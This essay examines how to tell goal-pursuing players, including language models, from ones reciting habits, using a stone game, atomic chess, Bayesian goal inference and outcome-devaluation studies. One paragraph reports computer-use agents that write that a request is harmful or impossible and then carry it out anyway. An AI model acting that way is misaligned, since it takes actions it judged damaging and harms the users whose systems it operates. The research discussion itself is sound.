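A game small enough to work out by hand shows how strong such evidence is. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player can win by always leaving a multiple of four. If the opponent then takes one stone, the player takes three; if two, two; and if three, one. Each pair of turns removes four stones, so the player again leaves a multiple of four, until no stones remain. The first player should therefore start by taking two, which leaves eight.

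Suppose two players know this rule but follow it imperfectly. Each player makes its intended move 90% of the time and each of the other two moves 5% of the time. Their opponent plays perfectly, and takes one stone whenever its own position is lost. To win, either player has to leave eight stones, then four, then none. A single wrong move loses the game, because the opponent makes no mistakes. Each player therefore wins 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the games in which it moves first.

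In the rule variant, whoever takes the last stone loses. To win, a player must now leave nine stones, then five, then one, so the right first move is to take one stone instead of two.

The first player, the goal-pursuer, wants to win under the new rule but can barely look ahead. It sees that leaving one stone wins, because the opponent has to take it. When it can't leave one stone, it chooses at random. The second player, the reciter, still tries to leave a multiple of four, and chooses at random when no move does that. The table shows how often each finds the three moves it needs.

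| Stones left | Winning move in the variant | Goal-pursuer finds it | Reciter finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Take one | 1/3 | 5% |
| 8 | Take three | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Take three | 90% | 1/3 |
| Chance of winning the game | | 10% | 0.6% |

The goal-pursuer's win rate falls from 73% to 10% even though it is trying to win throughout. An observer who sees only results will find it hard to tell the two players apart. The chance of losing ten games in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for the goal-pursuer and about 95% for the reciter. Ten straight losses are therefore only 2.7 times as likely from the reciter, so an observer who started out thinking the two equally likely should now think recitation about 73% likely. A player that always chose at random would win one game in 27, making ten straight losses about twice as likely as they are for the goal-pursuer.

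Losses carry so little information because the goal-pursuer rarely gets to use what it knows. It reaches four stones only if both of its random moves are right, which happens in one game in nine. In the other eight, the perfect opponent leaves it five stones and then one, and no move wins from either. A single win would be much stronger evidence, since it favours the goal-pursuer by 18 to 1, but the goal-pursuer wins only one game in ten.

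### Ten positions with three stones

Suppose a researcher skips the opening and shows the player ten separate positions under the variant's rule, all with three stones left, and asks for a move each time. The player takes two stones eight times, one stone once and three stones once.

Taking two leaves one stone and wins. The goal-pursuer would take two stones 90% of the time, while a random player would do so a third of the time. The chance of this exact run of answers is 0.9⁸ × 0.05², or about 0.00108, for the goal-pursuer and (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.000017, for the random player. The goal-pursuer is therefore about 64 times as likely as the random player to give these answers.

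The comparison with the reciter is far more lopsided. With three stones left, the reciter intends to take all three, because zero is a multiple of four. Each time the player takes two, the odds shift towards the goal-pursuer by a factor of 0.9/0.05, or 18. The one time it takes three, they shift back by the same factor, and taking one is a slip for both players. After the three cancels one of the twos, seven factors of 18 remain, and 18⁷ is about 612 million. Even after accounting for ten lost games, the odds would still be more than 200 million to 1.

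These odds describe two invented players, and they would shrink quickly in practice. The calculation assumes that the ten answers are independent, but a language model that sees the same question ten times may give the same answer each time for the same bad reason. The calculation also leaves out other explanations, such as a player with a habit of taking two stones, who would give these answers just as often as the goal-pursuer. That habit is plausible because taking two is the right first move in the familiar game.

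To tell a goal-pursuer from a player with a habit of taking two, the researcher can add positions with four stones, where the winning move is to take three. A goal-pursuer is 18 times as likely as the habitual player to give each correct answer there. The wording of the prompt also matters, because "Which move wins?" tests whether the player can find the winning move, while "It's your turn" comes closer to testing whether it prefers to make it.

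The test works because winning from three stones takes only one step of look-ahead. With ten stones left, the goal-pursuer chooses at random, so asking about its first move, even a thousand times, would not distinguish it from a player with no goal. A researcher should therefore look for preferences in positions where the player can see where its moves lead. For people new to a game, who seem to look about one step ahead, those are positions close to the end.

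For other players, the researcher has to find out how far ahead they look. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* shows how to estimate this from play in mazes and chess by inferring how much computation an agent spends before acting. Estimating it from the familiar game would be safer than estimating it from the test positions. Otherwise, the researcher could explain any odd preference by adjusting the player's supposed look-ahead until the goal fitted.

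*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on almost this game, with players taking one to three items from a pile, and scored single positions separately from whole games. The models are old by now. When GPT-4o had to write down a reason before moving, it found the winning move in 95% of positions in the version where whoever takes the last item wins. It found the best move in 19% of positions in Kayles, a game in which players knock down one pin or two adjacent pins and whoever knocks down the last pin wins.

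The prompts for both games told GPT-4o to try to win. An observer who saw only the Kayles results might have doubted that it was trying. The results from the simpler game make that doubt less reasonable but don't remove it, because GPT-4o could have learned the multiple-of-four rule from the many texts that explain it.

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, found the winning move in 75% of the positions in the simpler game. When Oh and colleagues had it restate the rules and work out a general strategy first, it found the winning move every time. That looks like a gain in competence, but restating how to win may also have drawn the model's attention to the goal.

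In one position, GPT-4o-mini made the losing move of taking three items 82.5% of the time. A player choosing at random wouldn't be so consistent, but consistency alone doesn't reveal a goal. After copies of the model debated the position for three rounds, they made the losing move 90% of the time.

### Is "leave one stone" just another habit?

A sceptic can accept all these calculations and still object that the player that takes two from three stones may have learned to leave one stone, just as the reciter learned to leave a multiple of four. The version of the game in which whoever takes the last stone loses is old and popular, so a language model's training data probably included descriptions of it.

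The researcher can answer by changing the win condition again. Suppose a player who leaves exactly two stones now wins at once, and a player who leaves fewer than two loses. With the same three stones, the winning move is now to take one, which differs from the winning move under either earlier rule.

| Win condition | Winning move from three stones | Habit of leaving a multiple of four | Habit of leaving one stone |
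|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the last stone wins | Take three | Take three | Take two |
| Taking the last stone loses | Take two | Take three | Take two |
| Leaving exactly two stones wins | Take one | Take three | Take two |

The new rule requires no more look-ahead than the old rule, so a goal-pursuer that understands it should switch to taking one. If slips are as frequent as before, three such answers in a row would favour the goal-pursuer over either habit by 18³ to 1, or 5,832 to 1.

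Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, on animals and people. They train a subject to do something for a reward, make the reward less attractive, and see whether the subject still does it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. The mice could fill up on that flavour before one test and on a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour the lever used to deliver, whereas mice pressing out of habit would have continued regardless.

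The human version shows how such a test can mislead. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained students to press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both worth money. They then announced that one of the two would now cost money. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 71 clearly shifted their key presses away from that item, while 36 changed much less.

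The 36 may not have been acting out of habit. They rated the devalued item as more pleasant than the other students did, and habit-like behaviour was more common among students who had misunderstood the announcement. Longer training didn't make habits more common. Of the 52 students who trained for three days, 40 clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that the extra practice left the three-day group less confused.

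A player that keeps leaving one stone under the new rule may likewise have misread it, so the researcher must first check that the player understands the rule. The students earned nothing during their test, so they couldn't learn the new values by trial and error. For the same reason, the researcher in the stone game shouldn't tell the player whether its answers were right until the end.

Failing to follow the new win condition isn't enough to show recitation. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that insensitivity to a changed outcome doesn't by itself confirm a habit, and that a positive test is also necessary. They trained rats to make two different responses to two different signals, with the same reward for both. The rats' responses were specific to the signals and didn't depend on the reward's current value, as one would expect of habits. Similar evidence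 of recitation would be a player taking three stones when three remain, two when two remain and two when ten remain, whatever the win condition. A player that follows neither the new rule nor the old pattern isn't reciting, and may simply be lost.

The sceptic would find it hard to maintain that the player has a separate habit for every win condition once the researcher invents conditions that nobody has written about. A "habit" that produces a suitable move for any win condition depends on what the move will lead to, which is what goal pursuit means here.

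### Errors that point somewhere

We can learn about a player's goal from some errors by considering what they would have achieved if the player had been right about the board. A goal-directed error is a losing move that makes sense as a step towards a particular goal if the player has a false belief or looks only a few moves ahead.

Suppose whoever takes the last stone loses, four stones remain, and the goal-pursuer miscounts them as three. It takes two, intending to leave the opponent the last stone, but two remain, so the opponent takes one and wins. A reciter that makes the same miscount takes three, leaves one stone and wins by accident. Even though the goal-pursuer's move loses, it is the one that fits a player trying to win under the new rule.

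In atomic chess, a player might use a knight to take a defended pawn two squares from the enemy king, thinking that the explosion will reach the king. It reaches only the neighbouring squares, so the player has given up a knight for a pawn. There is little reason to make such a capture in ordinary chess. By contrast, when a queen takes an undefended knight and disappears with it, the move would have won a piece in ordinary chess. An engine might rate both captures as serious mistakes, but only the first suggests that the player is trying to win by exploding the king.

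The queen's capture doesn't show that the player lacks the goal, since a habit can distract a player from its goal, just as useless keys distracted the maze agent that Arghal and colleagues tested. So errors that fit the new goal are evidence that the player is pursuing it, while errors that fit the old game mainly show where the player's first ideas come from.

People use errors in this way when they watch someone else. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* tested this with animations of an agent that made mistakes in its goal, its plan or its action. In the first experiment, the agent moved through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key worked only once, so an agent that didn't plan ahead could lock itself out permanently. The animations paused at certain points, and viewers picked the gem or gems they thought the agent was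 trying to collect. They earned more when they gave more weight to the true goal.

In one animation, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind more than one door. It uses its key on the first door instead of collecting two other keys it will need, then gets stuck at the second door. The 18 people in the analysis recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach the gem.

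The researchers compared these judgements with two models of how an observer might reason. The simpler one assumes that the agent knows the best route to every gem but occasionally makes a wrong move. When people became confident about the red gem, this model lowered its probability and raised that of the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. The fuller model also allows for agents that plan only a few steps ahead. Across all 16 animations, its estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

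In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one animation it spelled "paer", and the 27 people in the analysis were already confident that it meant "pear" before it corrected the mistake. The simpler model gave more weight to words such as "reap", which would have taken fewer moves to reach from "paer". A model that also allowed for confused goals matched people's judgements well, with a correlation of 0.86.

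In the maze, the simpler model matched people slightly better than the fuller models did when the agent had only slipped in carrying out a move. It also did well on planning mistakes in the block task, perhaps because the agent could undo them in a move or two. An observer who treats every error as a random slip will therefore go wrong mainly when the agent has followed a bad plan for some time, as a language model that misjudges an atomic position may well do.

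Viewers could often tell what the agent's goal was without being able to describe its mistake. When asked afterwards whether the agent had made a mistake, they noticed it 81% of the time in the maze and 70% with the blocks, and they never reported a mistake that hadn't happened. But they correctly identified slips in the action only 20% of the time.

People will also credit someone with a goal that is out of reach. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box through a maze. Participants judged which of two marked squares the player was aiming for. When only one square was reachable, their average confidence that it was the goal was 0.56 before they saw any moves and 0.24 after a move towards the unreachable square. Participants had reason to think the player might not have realised the square was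 unreachable, since when they tried such puzzles themselves, they took about 15 steps on average to recognise that a puzzle had no solution.

In all these experiments, viewers had to choose between goals and could not answer that the agent had none. None of the agents was reciting a memorised route. The results show that people can tell *which* goal an agent has from a failed attempt, but not that they can tell a failed attempt from aimless play. To do that, an observer has to consider that the player might be reciting memorised moves or playing at random, as in the stone game.

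### Inferring a goal from a plan that fails

The models in the gem and block experiments build on *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, which describes both how a limited agent plans and how an observer can work backwards from its moves. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a goal, such as the blue gem, and draws a search budget at random, on average 38 situations in the main tests.
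2. It searches for a route, usually examining the most promising situation next, but with some randomness.
3. When the budget runs out, it settles for the route to the last situation that it examined, even if this falls short of the goal.
4. It follows the route until the route ends or something unexpected happens, and then it searches again.

In the second step, the chance of examining situation *s* next is proportional to

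exp(−(c(s) + h(s, g)) / γ)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s, g) estimates the remaining distance to the goal g, and γ sets the amount of randomness. A situation that looks one step better is about 22,000 times as likely to come next when γ = 0.1, but only about seven times as likely when γ = 0.5.

This agent can fail even when it carries out every move as planned. In the mazes, its estimate of the distance to the gem ignores locked doors, so a square near the gem looks promising even if a locked door stands between them and the agent has no key. If its planning budget runs out there, the agent heads for that square anyway.

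The observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × P(moves | goal)

The last term is the difficult one, because the same goal can lead to many different plans. The researchers' method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), approximates it with a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every move, the method gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it and less to the others. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the plan's end, which saves a lot of computation. In hard cases, it can also bring back a goal it had dropped or replan from the point where a guess went wrong.

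In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. It picks up one key, passes another and opens the first door, so for a while it seems to be after the yellow gem. When it goes back for the second key, SIPS switches to rating the blue gem as more likely. The model that explains everything by random slips still rates the yellow gem as more likely, because it assumes an agent might well undo its earlier steps by chance.

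In the second example, the agent's goal is again the blue gem, but the agent never reaches it. It picks up a key and walks past the door to the red gem, and SIPS rules out red. It then ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze and uses its only key on the first of the doors in front of the blue gem. SIPS infers that the goal is the blue gem, and this inference doesn't change once the agent is stuck.

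The random-slip model identifies the red gem as the agent's goal. An older method, plan recognition, rates a goal as less likely the further the agent has strayed from the shortest route to it. Because this method assumes that every goal is still reachable, it gives the three gems equal probability after the failure.

Larger tests give more mixed results. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three quarters of an imperfect plan. One version of the random-slip model had an unrealistic advantage because it had advance information about which situations the agents would pass through.

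| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Random slips | Random slips with advance knowledge | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi collecting a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 79% | 100% |
| Gems, doors and keys | 3 | 70% | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 97% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

Plan recognition has the best scores, although it needs up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS. But most of these tasks don't allow irreversible failure, so they hardly test SIPS's main strength. The claim that SIPS can read a goal from a hopeless position rests mainly on worked examples and a small comparison with people. Over ten routes, six of them imperfect or failed, its judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of a handful of pilot participants, compared with 0.51 for the random-slip model with advance knowledge.

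SIPS also had an advantage, because the researchers generated the imperfect plans with the same planning model that SIPS assumes. When five people made the plans instead, SIPS still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the blocks.

The researchers gave some of the block-stacking agents a very poor way of judging distance, which only counted the parts of the goal still missing. These agents behaved so erratically that SIPS ranked the true goal first only 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, even when it assumed the same poor judgement. The agents had a goal by construction, yet their moves gave little evidence of what it was. If a language model judges atomic positions equally poorly, the lack of any visible direction in its play would be weak evidence against its having a goal.

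To use this approach on a chess variant, a researcher would list candidate models of the player and use each to predict the player's moves. One might be a version of Fairy-Stockfish that searches only a move or two ahead, another a network that copies moves from ordinary chess, and a third a program that picks legal moves at random. The researcher would give more weight to whichever predicts the moves best, regardless of who wins. The candidates should include several that pursue the goal but differ in how far they look ahead and in what false beliefs they hold, since the researcher could miss a real goal by modeling the planner poorly.

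### Changing the plan after a setback

The agent that went back for the second key made a recovery attempt, meaning that it changed its plan after a setback but still headed for the same outcome. Repeating the same action or doing something unrelated would not count as a recovery attempt.

The stone game can test whether a player is pursuing a goal. Suppose whoever takes the last stone loses, four stones remain, and the player announces that it will take three. The researcher removes one stone before the player moves and asks again. The player now has to take two to leave one. A player that sticks to its announced move takes three, and so does the reciter, because that leaves zero, a multiple of four. At the earlier rate of slips, an answer of two favours the goal-pursuer over each of the other two by 18 to 1.

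In an ordinary game, the setback comes from the opponent. Suppose that in atomic chess, White moves a knight from g1 to f3 and then to g5, where it attacks the f7 pawn next to Black's king. Black has meanwhile moved the e-pawn one square, so the queen on d8 can take the knight and does. Both pieces disappear in the explosion, and White has gained material but the attack has failed.

A player working from ordinary chess would want to recapture on g5, but there is nothing left to take. A player still aiming at the king could bring the other knight through c3 and e4 to c5, where it attacks the pawn on d7, which is also next to the king. Moving the knight to c3 is weak evidence of that aim, because the move is routine in ordinary chess. The jump to c5 is stronger evidence, because the pawn on d7 has several defenders and attacking it with the knight would pose no real threat in ordinary chess,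 whereas capturing it in atomic chess would win the game.

Sending the second knight to g5 instead would be harder to interpret. White might just be repeating the earlier move, or might have noticed that the queen is no longer there to take the knight, in which case repeating the move can be sensible. A researcher can check by putting Black's queen back on d8 and seeing whether White chooses a different move.

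Good play after a blunder isn't always recovery either. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained receives only the current board, so it handles the position after its own mistake like any other and plays the move that Stockfish would probably choose. In ordinary chess, this can look like a determined attempt to recover. Recovery is therefore better evidence of a goal in a rule variant, where the habitual moves from ordinary chess often differ from the moves that help a player win under the new rules.

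The absence of recovery attempts is hard to interpret. As with the builders that gave up when their tower fell, a player may stop trying because it thinks the position is hopeless, and against a perfect opponent it would usually be right. Testing against an opponent that sometimes makes mistakes is better, because a player with the goal then has a reason to keep trying.

The usual scores can even penalize recovery attempts. A losing chess player may set a trap, a move that loses faster against the best reply but wins if the opponent falls for it. Centipawn loss is calculated assuming strong replies, so the trap counts as another blunder. A quiet move that loses slowly gets a better score, even though it may give the player less chance of winning.

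## When a drop does count against goal pursuit

Low ability explains a lot of weak play, but using it to explain every defeat ignores the evidence. Some drops in performance should make an observer doubt that the player is trying to win.

### How much a drop shifts the odds

A drop is some evidence of recitation, because a player that pursues the win is less certain to do worse. Bayes' rule gives its weight:

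odds of recitation after a drop = odds before × P(drop | reciting) / P(drop | pursuing the win)

Suppose again that a reciter does worse 95 times in 100, and that an observer starts out thinking recitation and goal pursuit equally likely. The table uses invented numbers to show how the observer's conclusion depends on how hard the variant is for a player that pursues the win.

| Difficulty for a player pursuing the win | Its chance of doing worse | Chance of recitation after a drop | Chance of recitation if results hold up |
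|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Moderate | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Easy | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Trivial | 2% | 98% | 5% |

In the very hard variant, a drop barely changes the observer's 50% estimate, while steady results would halve the chance of recitation. A researcher who picks a hard variant because it seems a more demanding test will therefore learn little from a failure. Evidence against a goal has to come from variants that the player would find easy if it were trying to win.

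The effect of a drop also depends on how confident the observer was beforehand. If an observer is already 99% sure that a program pursues the win, perhaps because a programmer has inspected its objective, a drop in the easy variant lowers that confidence to about 91%.

Nobody can read a variant's difficulty off its rules, because a game that is easy for one player may be hard for another. A drop carries a lot of weight when four things are true of the same player:

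1. It states the changed rule correctly.
2. It finds the winning move when someone shows it the position in isolation.
3. It has enough time, or enough tokens, to find that move during the game.
4. It still plays the old move.

The first three make failure unlikely for a player that is trying to win. The fourth points to recitation in particular, since an ordinary blunder could be any bad move.

Three stones are left in a stone game where whoever takes the last stone loses. A researcher asks how many the player should take to win, and the player correctly answers two. The researcher then says it's the player's turn, and the player takes three, which was right under the old rule. At the earlier rate of slips, this one move favours recitation by 18 to 1, whereas ten lost games from the starting position favoured it by only 2.7 to 1.

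Repeating the same test has limited value because a lasting fault can affect every repetition. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a goal-pursuer has such a fault, such as misunderstanding how to enter a move, that makes it take three as often as the reciter does. Three such moves in a row would then favour recitation by about 50 to 1, instead of 5,832 to 1 if there were no chance of a fault, and more repetitions could never raise the odds above 50 to 1. Changing the wording, the position or the way the player enters its move would help more, because a single fault is less likely to affect every version.

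The second condition also needs care because asking which move wins reveals that a winning move exists. In a game, the player has to discover that. To avoid this hint, the researcher can mix in positions where no move wins.

A drop that meets all four conditions is evidence only that the player isn't pursuing a win under the current rules. It may take three because it is still trying to take the last stone, much as the repaired Stockfish would still play for checkmate in Horde.

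The chess experiments only partly meet these conditions. GPT-4 passed Wu and colleagues' comprehension check, but it was judging openings, not playing to win. In atomic chess, more reasoning reduced the models' losses, so they probably hadn't had enough time at the lower reasoning settings.

### Whose adaptation counts

Failing to adapt would be more serious if being an agent required adapting. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently.

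Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left 30%. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this will head left. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, it should head away from the side where the cheese usually is.

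A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A chess player looks a lot like the rock if it keeps making ordinary captures after the rules change so that captures cause explosions.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on whose adaptation counts. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because people usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone alters the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

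They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so the training process counts as an agent. The trained policy generally does not, because it is frozen once training ends and won't respond to a change in the effects of its actions.

For most trained players, then, the adaptation in this definition comes through further training, so a single test with frozen weights can't measure it. A drop also doesn't help decide whether the frozen player meets the definition, since the network that learned to copy Stockfish would probably fail it even if it won every game. To test a network together with its training, a researcher would have to retrain it under the new rule, as Tomašev and colleagues did when they trained AlphaZero for each of their chess variants.

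Language models are a plausible exception. Their weights are frozen too, but they can read a new rule in the prompt and respond to it. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up to the definition, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They tentatively put language models in the last and highest group, partly because people can teach them through the prompt.

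So if a language model ignores a rule it has read, that is some evidence that it isn't an agent in this sense. A chess network's failure to adapt is not such evidence if the network receives only the board, because it has no information about the change. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in their formal account, where an agent can adapt to a change made before it selects its policy, but not to one made afterwards without its knowledge.

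The definition also doesn't require a system to adapt *well*. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents compares a system's behaviour under two settings and counts any difference in the probabilities as a response. The atomic chess models pass that part easily, since their play collapsed when the prompt left out the rule.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure identifies exactly the right agents. One assumption is that every agent plays optimally after every change. The proof therefore doesn't cover players that adapt badly, so it can't show that they aren't agents.

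Counting any change in behaviour would be too generous by itself, because an unfamiliar prompt might confuse a model without teaching it anything. The procedure therefore includes a second check, in which the player's actions no longer affect the outcome. In the stone game, the researcher could announce that a coin toss will decide the winner whatever the players do. A player that left one stone in order to win now has no reason to adjust its moves to the win condition. If its moves still change whenever the win condition does, something other than winning may be driving them, though a person might also keep playing properly for fun.

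MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as varying in speed, in how many kinds of change it covers, and in effectiveness. They suggest measuring effectiveness by how much performance drops when the change is made. On this view, a large drop does make a player less of an agent in one respect. But effectiveness depends on competence as well as on the goal, so the drop could come from a lack of either.

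### Can bad planning excuse any failure?

A critic can object that "it has the goal but plays badly" can explain away any bad play. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the critic is right as long as behaviour is the only evidence. They describe a planner as a function that takes a reward, meaning a score for each possible action in each situation, and returns a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner returns that policy when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy. A player who gives away the queen at every opportunity could therefore still want to win.

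The same behaviour also fits very different goals. Suppose a player takes two stones when three remain and whoever takes the last stone loses.

| Planner | Reward | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the move that leads to the highest reward | Winning is good | Take two |
| Chooses the move that leads to the lowest reward | Winning is bad | Take two |
| Follows a fixed policy, whatever the reward | None | Take two |

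More games wouldn't help tell the three explanations apart, because all three can predict the same moves in every variant. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the player would do in any situation.

The simplest explanation of a player's behaviour isn't necessarily the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to generate the policy, so a program for "a fixed policy and no reward" is at most slightly longer than the program for the shortest pair. Turning a planner and reward into their opposites takes little more than two minus signs, so in any reasonable programming language, simplicity can't distinguish a player that wants to win from one that wants to lose and chooses backwards.

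They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would find sensible is longer than the fixed policy, because it has to record which choices are mistakes. This is less convincing. Wanting to win and looking one step ahead may be the shortest way to generate a player's moves, far shorter than a list of its moves in every position. The shortest program for the "fixed policy" would then work out each move from the goal, even though the fixed-policy explanation doesn't mention the goal.

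None of this supports confidence that the player has no goal. The explanation that it follows a fixed policy and wants nothing fits brilliant play as well as blunders, and behaviour can't distinguish it from the alternatives. Any failure could come from a player that has a goal but plans badly, and any success from one that has no goal but has learned enough moves. In discussing economists who infer what people want from what they choose, Armstrong and Mindermann similarly point out that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

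We can solve this problem by adding information that doesn't come from the disputed moves. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions normative assumptions. They infer that people must share some of them, since people routinely judge each other's aims and often agree.

One such addition is an independent measure of the planner's limits. A researcher can use separate tasks to measure which rules a player knows and how many moves ahead it sees. If the researcher then assumes that the player picks the outcome it prefers among those it can foresee, far fewer goals fit its play. For example, a player that wanted to lose and could see one step ahead wouldn't take two stones from three. This is still an assumption, because answers in the separate tasks are behaviour too, but an observer would need some reason to think that the player systematically chooses the opposite of what it wants.

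Looking inside the player can provide such reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. The call looks the same either way, but the calculations behind it differ, and someone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell which she had run. This works only if the parts of the algorithm mean what they seem to mean, and the same problem arises when reading a chess position from a network's internal activity.

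Predictions made before the test stop both sides from adjusting their explanations to fit the result. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves. The hypothesis that the player wants to win but has some unspecified flaw fits every move equally well, so it gives each a probability of about 3%. The hypothesis that the player is reciting gives the old best move a probability of 90%. If the player makes that move, the odds shift towards recitation by a factor of 27. But if the defender of the first hypothesis had measured the player's look-ahead beforehand and predicted this blunder with 80% confidence, the odds would shift by a factor of only 1.1. Bad planning is a fair explanation when someone has predicted the mistakes it would cause.

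### Knowing that a move is bad and playing it anyway

In unpropagated refutation, a model works out that a move is bad under the new rule but then submits it anyway through a software tool. This is awkward for anyone who defends a weak player. Co and Konuganti noticed it in the written reasoning of the atomic chess models. They argue that it differs from not knowing the rule, which seems right, since the prompt stated the rule and the model had just applied it.

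The pattern comes close to meeting the four conditions for a weighty drop, but a model that has refuted its favourite move may still play it because it has found nothing better or has come to doubt the refutation. The pattern is the strongest evidence against goal pursuit when the model has named a better move and still doesn't play it.

Co and Konuganti's own papers suggest more than one cause. One treats the pattern as evidence of "policy-level memorization", which suggests habit. Another describes a failure to work the changed rules into "global action selection", which suggests a faulty link between reasoning and choice. Someone who doubts that the models have a goal could add a third, that the models predicted the move would lose but had little preference for winning.

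Pursuing a goal too hard can produce the same pattern as weak goal pursuit, the third explanation and the one that would vindicate the sceptic. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. They sometimes write that a request is harmful or impossible, then go ahead because the user asked for it. One such request was for a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk. The paper calls this blind goal-directedness. When an agent disregards an outcome it knows to be bad, avoiding that outcome evidently didn't determine what it did, but another goal may have. In a chess test, that other goal could simply be finishing the answer.

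A fault between reasoning and choice would be a failure of competence, since competence includes carrying out the choice. Okcu and colleagues found signs of how such a fault might happen in their maze agent. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. Its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the written reasoning explicitly committed to a move, the preference had almost always settled before that commitment, typically 523 tokens earlier. A refutation that appears after the preference has settled may be too late to change the move.

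The written reasoning did affect the agent's choices, however. When Okcu and colleagues gave the agent the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed that text. So if the atomic chess models have a similar fault, their reasoning probably influences their moves, but some parts of it have too little effect. Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements alone don't identify the cause of each failure.

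*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in medicine. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of the language model Qwen 2.5 7B ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, although the two figures measure different things. The atomic chess cases are more striking because the model there wrote the information down itself, whereas a classifier may find information that the model can't use.

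Habit fits the atomic chess results particularly well because Co and Konuganti chose positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a trap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* shows how strong such habits can be when rewards are uncertain. Even when Google's Gemma 2 models reasoned correctly in writing, 64% of their choices went to the option with the best rewards among the few they had tried. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, however low the reward. In one test it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model.

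Training can narrow the gap between reasoning and action, but this doesn't show what caused the gap. Reinforcement learning narrowed it for the Gemma models. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports that, in a similar task, a model trained to read research papers turned correct reasoning into the correct action 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. Rewarding a model for good results could strengthen its goal, repair the link between its reasoning and its choices, or replace one habit with a better one.

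A more informative test would start with positions where the model has refuted a move in writing and named a better one. The researcher would then change one thing at a time and count how often the model still plays the refuted move.

| Change | If the goal is weak | If the link is faulty | If habit wins out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refuted move was never good in ordinary chess | Little change | Little change | Much less often |
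| The model compares its move with its own reasoning before submitting it | Little change | Much less often | Somewhat less often |
| The reasoning stays the same, but winning matters more | Less often | Little change | Little change |

For the first change, the researcher needs refuted moves that are equally bad and equally easy to refute but differ only in how good they would have been under the old rules.

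The second change resembles a method that works elsewhere. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent writes down specific suspicions about an action and tests them before carrying it out. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, agents using this method completed 84.7% of tasks, 14.9 percentage points more than with the best alternative. Raising suspicions helped substantially only when the agent settled on them before it started testing. The paper concludes that agents have an underused capacity to catch their own mistaken actions.

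Even if a model's play improves after such a check, it may have changed its move only because the question implied that something was wrong. The researcher should therefore ask for the same check after good moves. A model that keeps the good moves and drops the refuted ones is using information about their outcomes.

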